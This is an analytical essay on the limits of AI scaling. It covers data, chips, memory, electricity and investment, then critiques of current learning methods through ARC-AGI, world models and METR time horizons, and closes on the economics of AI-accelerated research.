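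Data other than text is also much more plentiful. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> tokens of video, and 10<sup>17</sup> a year from sensors in connected devices. But a frame of video holds less meaning than a paragraph, and most sensor readings resemble the ones before them. Nobody knows how many tokens of video or sensor data would replace one token of good prose. Some publishers also sell access to text that is not freely available. For example, The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon in May 2025.

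### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines a processor with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold the model's numbers and deliver them to the processor quickly. Packaging mounts these parts close together on a shared base and connects them with wiring. A shortage of any one of processors, memory or packaging can delay the finished product. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI processor. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, so makers cannot respond quickly to a rise in demand.

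The supply of AI computing has still grown quickly. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, reaching the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Capacity for running AI agents grew faster, by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips suit that work better. Epoch AI expects that growth to slow too.

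If training runs grow fivefold a year and the supply of chips grows only 2.5 times, the largest run must take twice as large a share of all chips each year. A run that took 2% of the world's AI chips would take 64% five years later. No company could get that many, since Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that a single AI company owns between 10% and 40% of the chips at any time and needs most of them for experiments and customers. A company could make its runs a few times longer, but beyond that, newer chips and methods would make the model obsolete. Within a few years, the largest runs would have to slow towards the growth rate of the chip supply.

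Memory is the tightest part of the chip supply in late 2026. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory, so each factory that switches to it produces much less memory in total. Supply agreements and AI orders take about half of available memory capacity, according to figures from the market researcher IDC in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, and shipments of phones and computers to fall about 14%.

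AI companies have been getting more memory by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. They can't get much more this way, because going from half of the world's memory to all of it would only double their supply, which is less than one year's growth at the recent pace. Further growth has to come from new factories, chips that need less memory for the same work, or models that use less.

Dylan Patel, who heads the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the constraint to move again. He argued in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (March 2026) that the final limit by 2030 will be the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. He estimated that they could cap new AI computing at about 200 gigawatts a year, measured by the power the chips need.

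That cap is far above current production. Patel put deployment in 2026 at roughly 20 gigawatts, so reaching 200 by 2030 would mean growing by a factor of about 1.8 a year. If the computing that chips deliver per watt also keeps doubling every 2.7 years, the computing added would grow by a factor of about 2.3 a year, only slightly slower than now. The shortage of these machines might therefore slow growth only a little before 2030, although it would matter a great deal afterwards.

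### Electricity

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, April 2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). A thousand terawatt-hours a year is an average of 114 gigawatts, or about 3% of the electricity the world generates, so the world can generate enough.

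The difficulty is getting enough power to a particular place at a particular time. According to the IEA, waits for grid connections and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory are slowing construction. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply, and developers will not build all of them. Some developers have installed their own gas turbines while they wait for a connection, but makers of large turbines already have several years of orders to fill. Others build where the grid has spare power or agree to cut their use when demand is high.

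The IEA's projection is hard to reconcile with Patel's. Three quarters of the increase is about 44 gigawatts of average use added over five years, or 9 a year, but Patel counts 20 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026 alone. Data centres seldom draw their full rated power, which could explain much of the gap if deployment stayed at 20 gigawatts a year, but not if it reached 200 in 2030. At half their rated power, the data centres added in that one year would use almost as much electricity as the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use. If the IEA is right, other shortages or weaker demand will limit AI long before the supply of ASML's machines does.

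A single training run needs a large supply of electricity, either at one site or split between a few sites connected by fast enough cables. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts at current growth rates, and that American construction can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) lists Colossus 2 as the largest then operating, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers. The largest run of 2030 would need as much power as 4 to 17 such sites.

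Voters can keep a data centre out of a county that has plenty of electricity. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

### How fast a single run can go

Even with unlimited chips and power, training a model would still take time. The chips adjust the model's weights in steps, one batch of text at a time, and each step needs the weights from the previous step. More chips can process a larger batch in the same time, but beyond some size a larger batch hardly improves the direction of the adjustment, so extra chips no longer reduce the number of steps.

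Each step also takes a minimum time. The calculation has to pass through the model's layers in order and then back again. A large model's layers are spread over many chips, which must exchange results before the next layer can begin. Adding chips reduces each chip's share of the arithmetic, but the exchanges still take time and eventually account for most of the step.

Suppose a model has 200 layers, and each needs at least 100 microseconds per step for its forward and backward calculations, including the exchanges. One step then takes at least 0.02 seconds. A 90-day run lasts 7.8 million seconds, which allows at most 390 million steps. If a step can make good use of 10 million tokens, the run can process at most 3.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens, however many chips the company owns. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would take about 4.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> operations.

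*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives a much more detailed calculation. It found that in a three-month run, moving data would start to leave chips idle above about 10<sup>28</sup> operations. Above about 10<sup>31</sup>, the run would be impossible even if the company let its chips stand idle most of the time. If runs grew fivefold a year from 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2025, they would reach 10<sup>28</sup> in about 2028 and 10<sup>31</sup> in about 2032.

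This limit is the closest thing to a technical barrier among the inputs, because more money cannot overcome it unless the design changes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph noted that much larger runs would be possible if larger batches were useful or if models had fewer, wider layers. Faster connections between chips would also help. A longer run would help a little, since doubling the time doubles the number of steps. A company that reached the limit could still train several models at once or run its finished models for longer on each problem.

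The growth of reinforcement learning has changed the problem since 2024. Thousands of copies of a model can attempt tasks at the same time while exchanging little data, so chips in different places can easily share the job. But each attempt can take a long time. A model that writes 100 tokens a second needs almost three hours for an attempt of a million tokens. If training waited for every attempt to finish before updating the weights, a 90-day run would fit fewer than 800 rounds. Developers reduce the wait by updating the weights while some attempts are still running, but those attempts then come from a slightly outdated model. The delay matters more as models learn to do longer tasks.

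### Money

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. These plans total about $740 billion, most of it connected with AI. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that the same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025. If their spending kept growing 1.8-fold each year, it would reach $7.8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of what the American economy produces in a year. That is close to impossible, so this growth will have to slow within a few years even if the investments do well.

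Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for a leading training run costs about $500 million, and they expect the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. They warn that companies may cut spending sharply if revenue is lower than expected. They give the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted. Customers could get more useful models for less money. If companies did cut back, progress would depend much more on better algorithms.

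The *International AI Safety Report* includes scenarios for 2030 that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) developed. In one of them, progress stalls. The historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Faster flight was physically possible, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but fuel was expensive and few people would pay the fares. AI could level off in the same way if faster progress were possible but unprofitable. The OECD also considers slower progress, continued progress and acceleration plausible.

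The evidence on returns is mixed. If the equipment the four companies buy in 2026 lasts five years, it will cost them about $150 billion a year before they pay for electricity or staff. Some of their customers are growing fast enough to make that seem manageable. Patel projected in March 2026 that Anthropic would add about $6 billion of revenue a month for ten months. But *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026) describes circular deals, in which OpenAI pays Nvidia for chips and Nvidia invests in OpenAI. The heads of Alphabet and OpenAI and the founder of Amazon have acknowledged signs of a bubble, although all three expect the technology to keep improving.

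*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates from five benchmarks that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. A company that stopped increasing its budget could therefore still offer its customers much more each year. But its competitors' prices are falling too, so a company that spends billions of dollars training a model may have only a year or so to earn the money back before someone sells the same ability for a thirteenth of the price.

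### Which limits would halt growth?

Experts disagree about how serious these shortages are. AI100, the long-running Stanford study, published its third report in November 2026. Its panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but thinks scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that computing for the leading models costs too much. Constantin also quotes the panel's conclusion that AI "is not yet paying its way", because the panel finds no clear effect of AI in macroeconomic data or companies' returns.

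The panel does not predict that progress will stop. It expects developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. Longer reasoning helps with the shortage of text, but it uses a lot of computing and so increases the demand for chips and electricity. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reports the panel's finding that the next five years should be as surprising as the past five if the current pace continues.

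Suleyman, by contrast, has no doubt that training runs will keep growing, because many advances in hardware and software are happening together. The largest runs grew a trillion-fold between 2010 and 2025, from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or about 6.3 times a year. *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (Suleyman, 2026), a version of the essay for *MIT Technology Review*, argues that people consistently underestimate such trends because they evolved to expect steady, linear change. Suleyman has a commercial interest in continued growth, since his employer, Microsoft, sells computing and designs its own AI chips.

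His argument is strongest where the inputs multiply, because the total can keep rising when one input stalls. If chips become twice as fast, companies buy twice as many and software makes each operation twice as useful, the total rises eightfold. If companies buy no more chips than before, it still rises fourfold. Similarly, a shortage of text has done less damage than many people expected because better methods, checked solutions and extra computing can partly make up for it.

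The argument fails for inputs that are needed together. A processor is useless without memory, and a finished chip is useless without electricity. If the supply of processors doubles while memory grows by half, companies can complete only 50% more chips. Chips, memory, packaging, power and buildings are all needed together, so the one whose supply grows slowest limits the rest. The AI100 panel is right that these constraints are real, but all of them have eased when companies spent enough money and waited for factories or power lines to be built.

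A few limits are firmer. The stock of human text is finite, and people add to it slowly. A three-month training run cannot go far beyond 10<sup>31</sup> operations with designs like today's. Energy limits rule out a repeat of the trillion-fold increase that Suleyman describes, at least on conventional chips. A run of 10<sup>38</sup> operations would use more energy than the world now consumes in 500 years, even if chips reached Ho and colleagues' estimated ceiling of 207 times the H100's efficiency. If runs kept growing at their historical rate of 6.3 times a year, they would reach that size in 2040, so the trend must end before then.

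Between now and 2030, growth in the size of the largest training runs is more likely to slow than to stop. If they started from 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2025 and grew fivefold a year, they would reach 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> in 2030. If they grew only as fast as recent chip sales, at 2.5 times a year, they would reach 10<sup>28</sup> in 2030 and take almost four more years to reach 3 × 10<sup>29</sup>.

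## Do today's learning methods lack something that scale cannot supply?

Several leading researchers doubt that today's training methods can turn more computing power into the abilities that models still lack. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that the field was returning to an age of research after an age of scaling that began in 2020. His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. Two months earlier, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued on the same podcast that language models are the wrong starting point because they learn to imitate what people write instead of learning from the results of their own actions.

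Critics of current methods mostly point to four abilities: solving unfamiliar problems, learning from few examples, learning after release, and modelling the physical world.

### Solving unfamiliar problems

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. By this definition, a program that has practised a million puzzles of one kind may be skilled at them without being intelligent. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, measures how efficiently an agent turns information from its surroundings into a working strategy.

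In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Almost every puzzle has its own rule. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small video games. The agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and on how many actions it takes compared with first-time human players.

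| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Contest winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
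| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table come from a simple program that connects every model to the games in the same way. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a program that also preserved the model's reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest effort setting, the model used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected current methods to lack this efficiency, with AI needing far more actions than people even when it won, but that prediction failed within six months.

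The games are still a narrow kind of unfamiliar problem, because their rules never change and involve no chance, and each has a fixed goal. ARC Prize therefore does not count Astra as artificial general intelligence. By its definition, such a system could learn everything people can learn, and would do so just as efficiently. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a fourth version, planned for early 2027, will test what the organisers call the "invention gap". Its tasks will require coming up with new ideas as well as applying known ones.

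### Learning from few examples

Researchers call a learner sample-efficient if it needs few examples to reach a given level of skill. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, at least 100,000 times as much. A common reply is that children inherit much of their learning from evolution. Sutskever answered that people also learn programming and mathematics quickly, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and beats a classmate who practised for 100, although the classmate will probably have the better career.

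To measure sample efficiency directly, some researchers train a model from scratch on about a thousand ARC puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* did this in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card, but the same small model scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The winners of the 2025 contest had reached 24% there, but they needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

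Neural networks may not be the most economical way to learn such rules. The program in Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* uses no neural network. It searches for short pieces of code that reproduce the example grids, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural network that won in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, more than either had alone. These methods suit puzzles with short, exact rules, but nobody has used them to learn a language from the amount of speech a child hears.

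How much this gap matters depends on whether pretraining counts as experience. Astra learned each game from fewer actions than a person needed, but only after training on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. A developer can pretrain a model once and use it for every later task. The need for many examples is harder to avoid where few exist and no simulator can generate more, as with a disease that doctors have recorded in only fifty patients.

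### Learning after release

A person in a new job gets better at it for months. A language model's weights stay fixed after release, so it starts its hundredth task for an employer with the same weights as its first. A system capable of continual learning would keep improving from its own experience without losing what it already knows.

Continuing to train the network can go wrong in two ways. All its skills share the same weights, so adjusting them for a new task can damage old skills. The network can also lose its ability to learn. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on thousands of image-sorting tasks in a row. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the sequence to 77% on the 2,000th task, about the same as a network without hidden layers. Continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used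 units to random values stopped the decline. This remedy is not yet standard in language models.

Developers have so far relied mostly on written memory. A model can learn a good deal within a task from its context, the text it has already seen and produced, and it can save notes in files. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games, turned out to be a good test of this kind of memory. In July 2026 the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, called GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% scandalous for a model that could refute famous conjectures. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to the official testing program, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages when the record got too long. As a result, the model had to keep working out the game again. When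 OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old messages, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further with the same model. They had it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 95.35%. That score is slightly inflated, because the researchers took any game that scored below 80, reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, but this can't explain a rise from 13%. The Decoder reports that Chollet now accepts such settings as fair if they were not built for the test and are available to all customers.

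The results show that a model with fixed weights can learn a small world in an afternoon, but not that notes can replace years of experience. Someone who reads and writes 50,000 tokens each working day gets through about 12 million in a year, about 70 times what fitted in the model's context in OpenAI's test. A summary has to leave most of that out. Notes also hold only what the model can put into words, and Dreyfus's experienced driver could not write down how he knows when to change gear.

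### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs. He said on a podcast that year, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models), as Fortune (2025) reports. He thinks LLMs lack a world model, which predicts what would happen next if a machine took a given action in the present situation. A machine with a good world model can compare the predicted results of several actions before carrying one out.

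LeCun argues that this is much harder to learn from video than from text. A language model can give a probability to each of the 100,000 or so tokens that might come next, but a video model can't do the same for every possible next frame. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, versions. If the video model has to produce a single frame, training pushes it towards an average of the possible futures. When a ball might bounce left or right, the average shows a faint ball on each side.

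LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the next video frame instead of its pixels (Bae, 2026). One network summarizes each frame as a list of numbers, and another predicts the next list from the current one. The summary can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves. Training needs a safeguard, because if the first network gave every frame the same list, the second would predict perfectly and neither would learn anything.

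AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion to develop this approach. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that studies from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the choice of prediction target but found that current models were still brittle. Researchers who agree that the gap exists still disagree about how to fill it, and other groups are building world models that generate video or predict how objects will move in three dimensions.

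LeCun has not softened his view. In July 2026 he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as industrial video (French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026)). In Seoul on October 12 he pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, yet no company has a car that can drive anywhere a person can, or a robot that does new tasks without training (凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026)).

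The teenager is a poor example of learning from little experience, because a 16-year-old has had about 90,000 waking hours of practice at seeing and moving. But the example does fit LeCun's plan to let machines learn from watching the world before they learn to act in it. His claim that language models lack world models is too broad. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra wrote down the objects, their positions and the rules that governed them in a compact notation of its own, and used it to plan. Language models can evidently build a world model when the world is a small grid with exact rules. LeCun's stronger evidence concerns noisy, continuous signals.

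### How errors compound

LeCun used to give another, mathematical reason for doubting language models. In lectures from 2023 he argued that if each step of an answer has a fixed chance of going wrong, the chance that the whole answer is right shrinks exponentially with its length. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. Half of all runs have failed when *p<sup>n</sup>* = 1/2, which gives *n* = ln 2 / (−ln *p*), or roughly 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate.

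| Success per step | Steps after which half of runs have failed |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | about 693 |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 |

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step will usually fail at a task of a few hundred steps. But by the same formula, cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets the agent manage tasks ten times as long. The calculation also assumes that any mistake ruins the task, whereas an agent that repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes gets as far as one that makes a tenth as many.

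METR's time horizons show how far this has gone in practice. METR's researchers estimate how long a human expert takes to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then fit a curve to a model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was 14.5 hours, more than 200 times as long. The horizon doubled about every four and a half months between the two.

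In March 2025, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2019 was about seven months, or growth of 3.3 times a year. After revising its tasks in January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of three to four months for models since 2024, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Some of the difference came from the new tasks. METR (2026) reports that the revision lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend between them steeper.

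Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant failure rate fitted METR's earlier data well. Under this assumption, an agent with a 50% horizon of *h* succeeds at a task of length *t* with probability 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>, so its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 that would be 4.7 hours, but METR estimated 1 hour and 3 minutes.

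Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data with a slightly more flexible formula, 2<sup>−(*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is less than 1. This persuaded Ord that the rate probably does fall (*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*). The last column below uses a *k* of 0.43, which reproduces both of METR's figures for Opus 4.6.

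| Task length (50% horizon = 1) | Success at a constant failure rate | Success at a falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 77% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 15% |

Agents therefore succeed more often on long tasks than LeCun's argument implied, but less often on short ones. A 50% horizon of 14 hours is of little use to an employer who needs 99% reliability. The failure rate may also fall even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. The failure rate is constant for each kind, yet overall success is 75% at one hour and still 47% at ten.

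METR warns that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Models now succeed at most of these tasks, so there are few results near the point where the fitted curve crosses 50%, and small choices in the analysis change the estimate. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, and some recent horizons fell by up to 20%. METR can no longer measure precisely how fast the longest horizons are growing. Still, a 200-fold increase in three years is strong evidence against any fixed limit on the length of tasks that language models can do, at least in software.

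### What the mathematics of 2026 changes

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the speed of a fluid in the Navier–Stokes equations can become infinite under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out.

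These proofs refute the claim that language models can only repeat or lightly rearrange their training text, since the proofs did not appear in any text. They also refute the claim that compounding errors make long reasoning impossible. LeCun said in Seoul that language models do well at mathematics and programming because these involve predictable sequences, but that explanation fits poorly with a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years.

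Automatic checking explains much of the success. If a model gets each step of a 10,000-step proof right 99% of the time, its chance of producing a flawless proof without checking is about 2 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. If a program checks each step and the model retries the ones that fail, it needs only about 10,100 attempts in all. Checking stops mistakes from accumulating and gives reinforcement learning a reliable score. The search is still hard, because most valid steps lead nowhere and the model must pick out the promising ones.

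Much other work, such as planning a merger or a legal strategy, has no such checker, and the results may take years to arrive. A sceptic can therefore still hold that current methods reach superhuman ability only where answers are easy to check, as Gary Marcus expected of reasoning models. How much work this leaves out is uncertain, because many tasks have partial checks. Programmers can test software even when they can't prove it correct, and laboratories can test a proposed molecule.

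The claim that AI cannot originate deep ideas also still stands in a weaker form, because people had posed both problems precisely long before. Faisal reports the ARC Prize team's view that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. The origin of the Navier–Stokes method is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. Lerchner's abstraction barrier, which concerns the formation of new concepts, would need a different test, such as whether AI can produce a new theory that changes which questions scientists ask.

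The proofs also provide little evidence about the other gaps. A system could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be unable to load a dishwasher, need vast amounts of text to train, and keep the same weights after training.

### Adding what is missing

These four critics describe a limit of one method, which the field can replace, and none of them thinks the missing abilities are beyond machines. LeCun and Sutskever both run companies that are trying to build machines that have them, and Sutskever guessed in 2025 that a system able to learn like a person was five to twenty years away.

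The first ARC-AGI test is the clearest example. Over four years of scaling, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, scores rose from 0% to 5%. Later in 2024, o3, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 75.7%, although OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles (ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*). Chollet was right that scaling pretraining would not be enough, but the remedy built on language models rather than replacing them. ARC Prize (2025) ranked reasoning systems with the invention of language models, but maintained that general intelligence still needs new ideas.

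The additions don't have to be large. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, compressed an open model of 176 billion parameters to run on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. The agents tested guesses about each game with short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. No single component accounted for the result. The system is so different from the plain text predictor that LeCun and Sutton criticised that it is hard to say whether its success counts against them.

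This reply is weak because no failure could refute it. A new method might always be about to appear. The reply also doesn't include any estimate of how long the wait will be. Researchers took about four months after the launch of ARC-AGI-3 to discover that their models were not retaining their own reasoning. They took 17 years after *Perceptrons* to popularise a good way of training hidden layers. Nearly 40 years after the self-driving car near Munich, they still haven't built one that can drive everywhere.

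## Will AI research slow as it gets harder, or speed up as AI does it?

How soon researchers find a missing method depends on how many of them are looking and how hard the remaining discoveries are. Economists have measured both in other industries. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, started from a simple equation:

rate of progress = research productivity × number of researchers

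From the early 1970s to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Over the same period, the number of researchers working on chips grew 18-fold, so each one contributed about an eighteenth as much to the rate of progress. Each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before. Bloom and colleagues, who count researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, also found falling research productivity in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

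Chip research has had diminishing returns. If chipmakers had stopped expanding their research staff in 1971, chips would still have improved, but more and more slowly. AI progress would probably slow in the same way if people did all the research, because no company can keep expanding its staff by a fixed percentage for ever. But AI systems now do some of the research.

### When the feedback speeds up and when it fades

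*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an "intelligence explosion" might not follow even if machines can design better machines. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine much cleverer than people could do this, and that an explosion would unquestionably follow.

They measure research progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train a model of a given ability. The computing needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Each gain in efficiency uses up some of the easier discoveries, so the next gain takes more research, but it also makes models more capable on the same computers, so they can do more of that research.

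Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, and the number of people and computers stays the same. If each doubling lets the AI increase the research done per month by a quarter, the second doubling takes 12 × 1.5 / 1.25 = 14.4 months. If each doubling lets the AI double the research done per month, the second takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months.

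| Doubling | Months, if research rises by a quarter each time | Months, if research doubles each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 14.4 | 9 |
| 3rd | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| 4th | 20.7 | 5.1 |
| 5th | 24.9 | 3.8 |

In the last column, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the times never add up to more than 48 months. If that pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after four years, but a shortage or a physical limit would slow the doublings before then.

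Cunningham and colleagues state the general condition with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Progress speeds up without any extra people or computers if

ε<sub>Ȧ,A</sub> + ε<sub>Ȧ,C</sub> × ε<sub>C,A</sub> > 1

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *Ȧ* is how much it improves in a given time, and *C* is the models' ability. The first term covers the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. The product covers the feedback in which better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models improve the algorithms. The threshold is 1 because if efficiency doubles, the improvement per month must also double to keep the same percentage growth. The sum is about 0.74 in the middle column of the table and 1.42 in the last. For chips, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a first term of about 0.8, so progress would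 have slowed without more researchers.

For AI, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At the ECI's recent pace of about 16.6 points a year, AI would have to make research ten times as productive every year to meet the condition, while a 9% gain per point would make it about four times as productive. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the true figure has been rising.

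### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study of this feedback inside a company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed employees and examined records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The records covered unreleased models, which METR did not test itself. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's released models.

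The main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The real uncertainty is wider because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, the interval covers only the imprecision of each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

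| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| Range under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Judgment of most of METR's team | about 2 |

The team also based its judgment on evidence other than benchmarks, and its members didn't all agree. METR said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. All of this concerns well-specified tasks whose results someone can grade.

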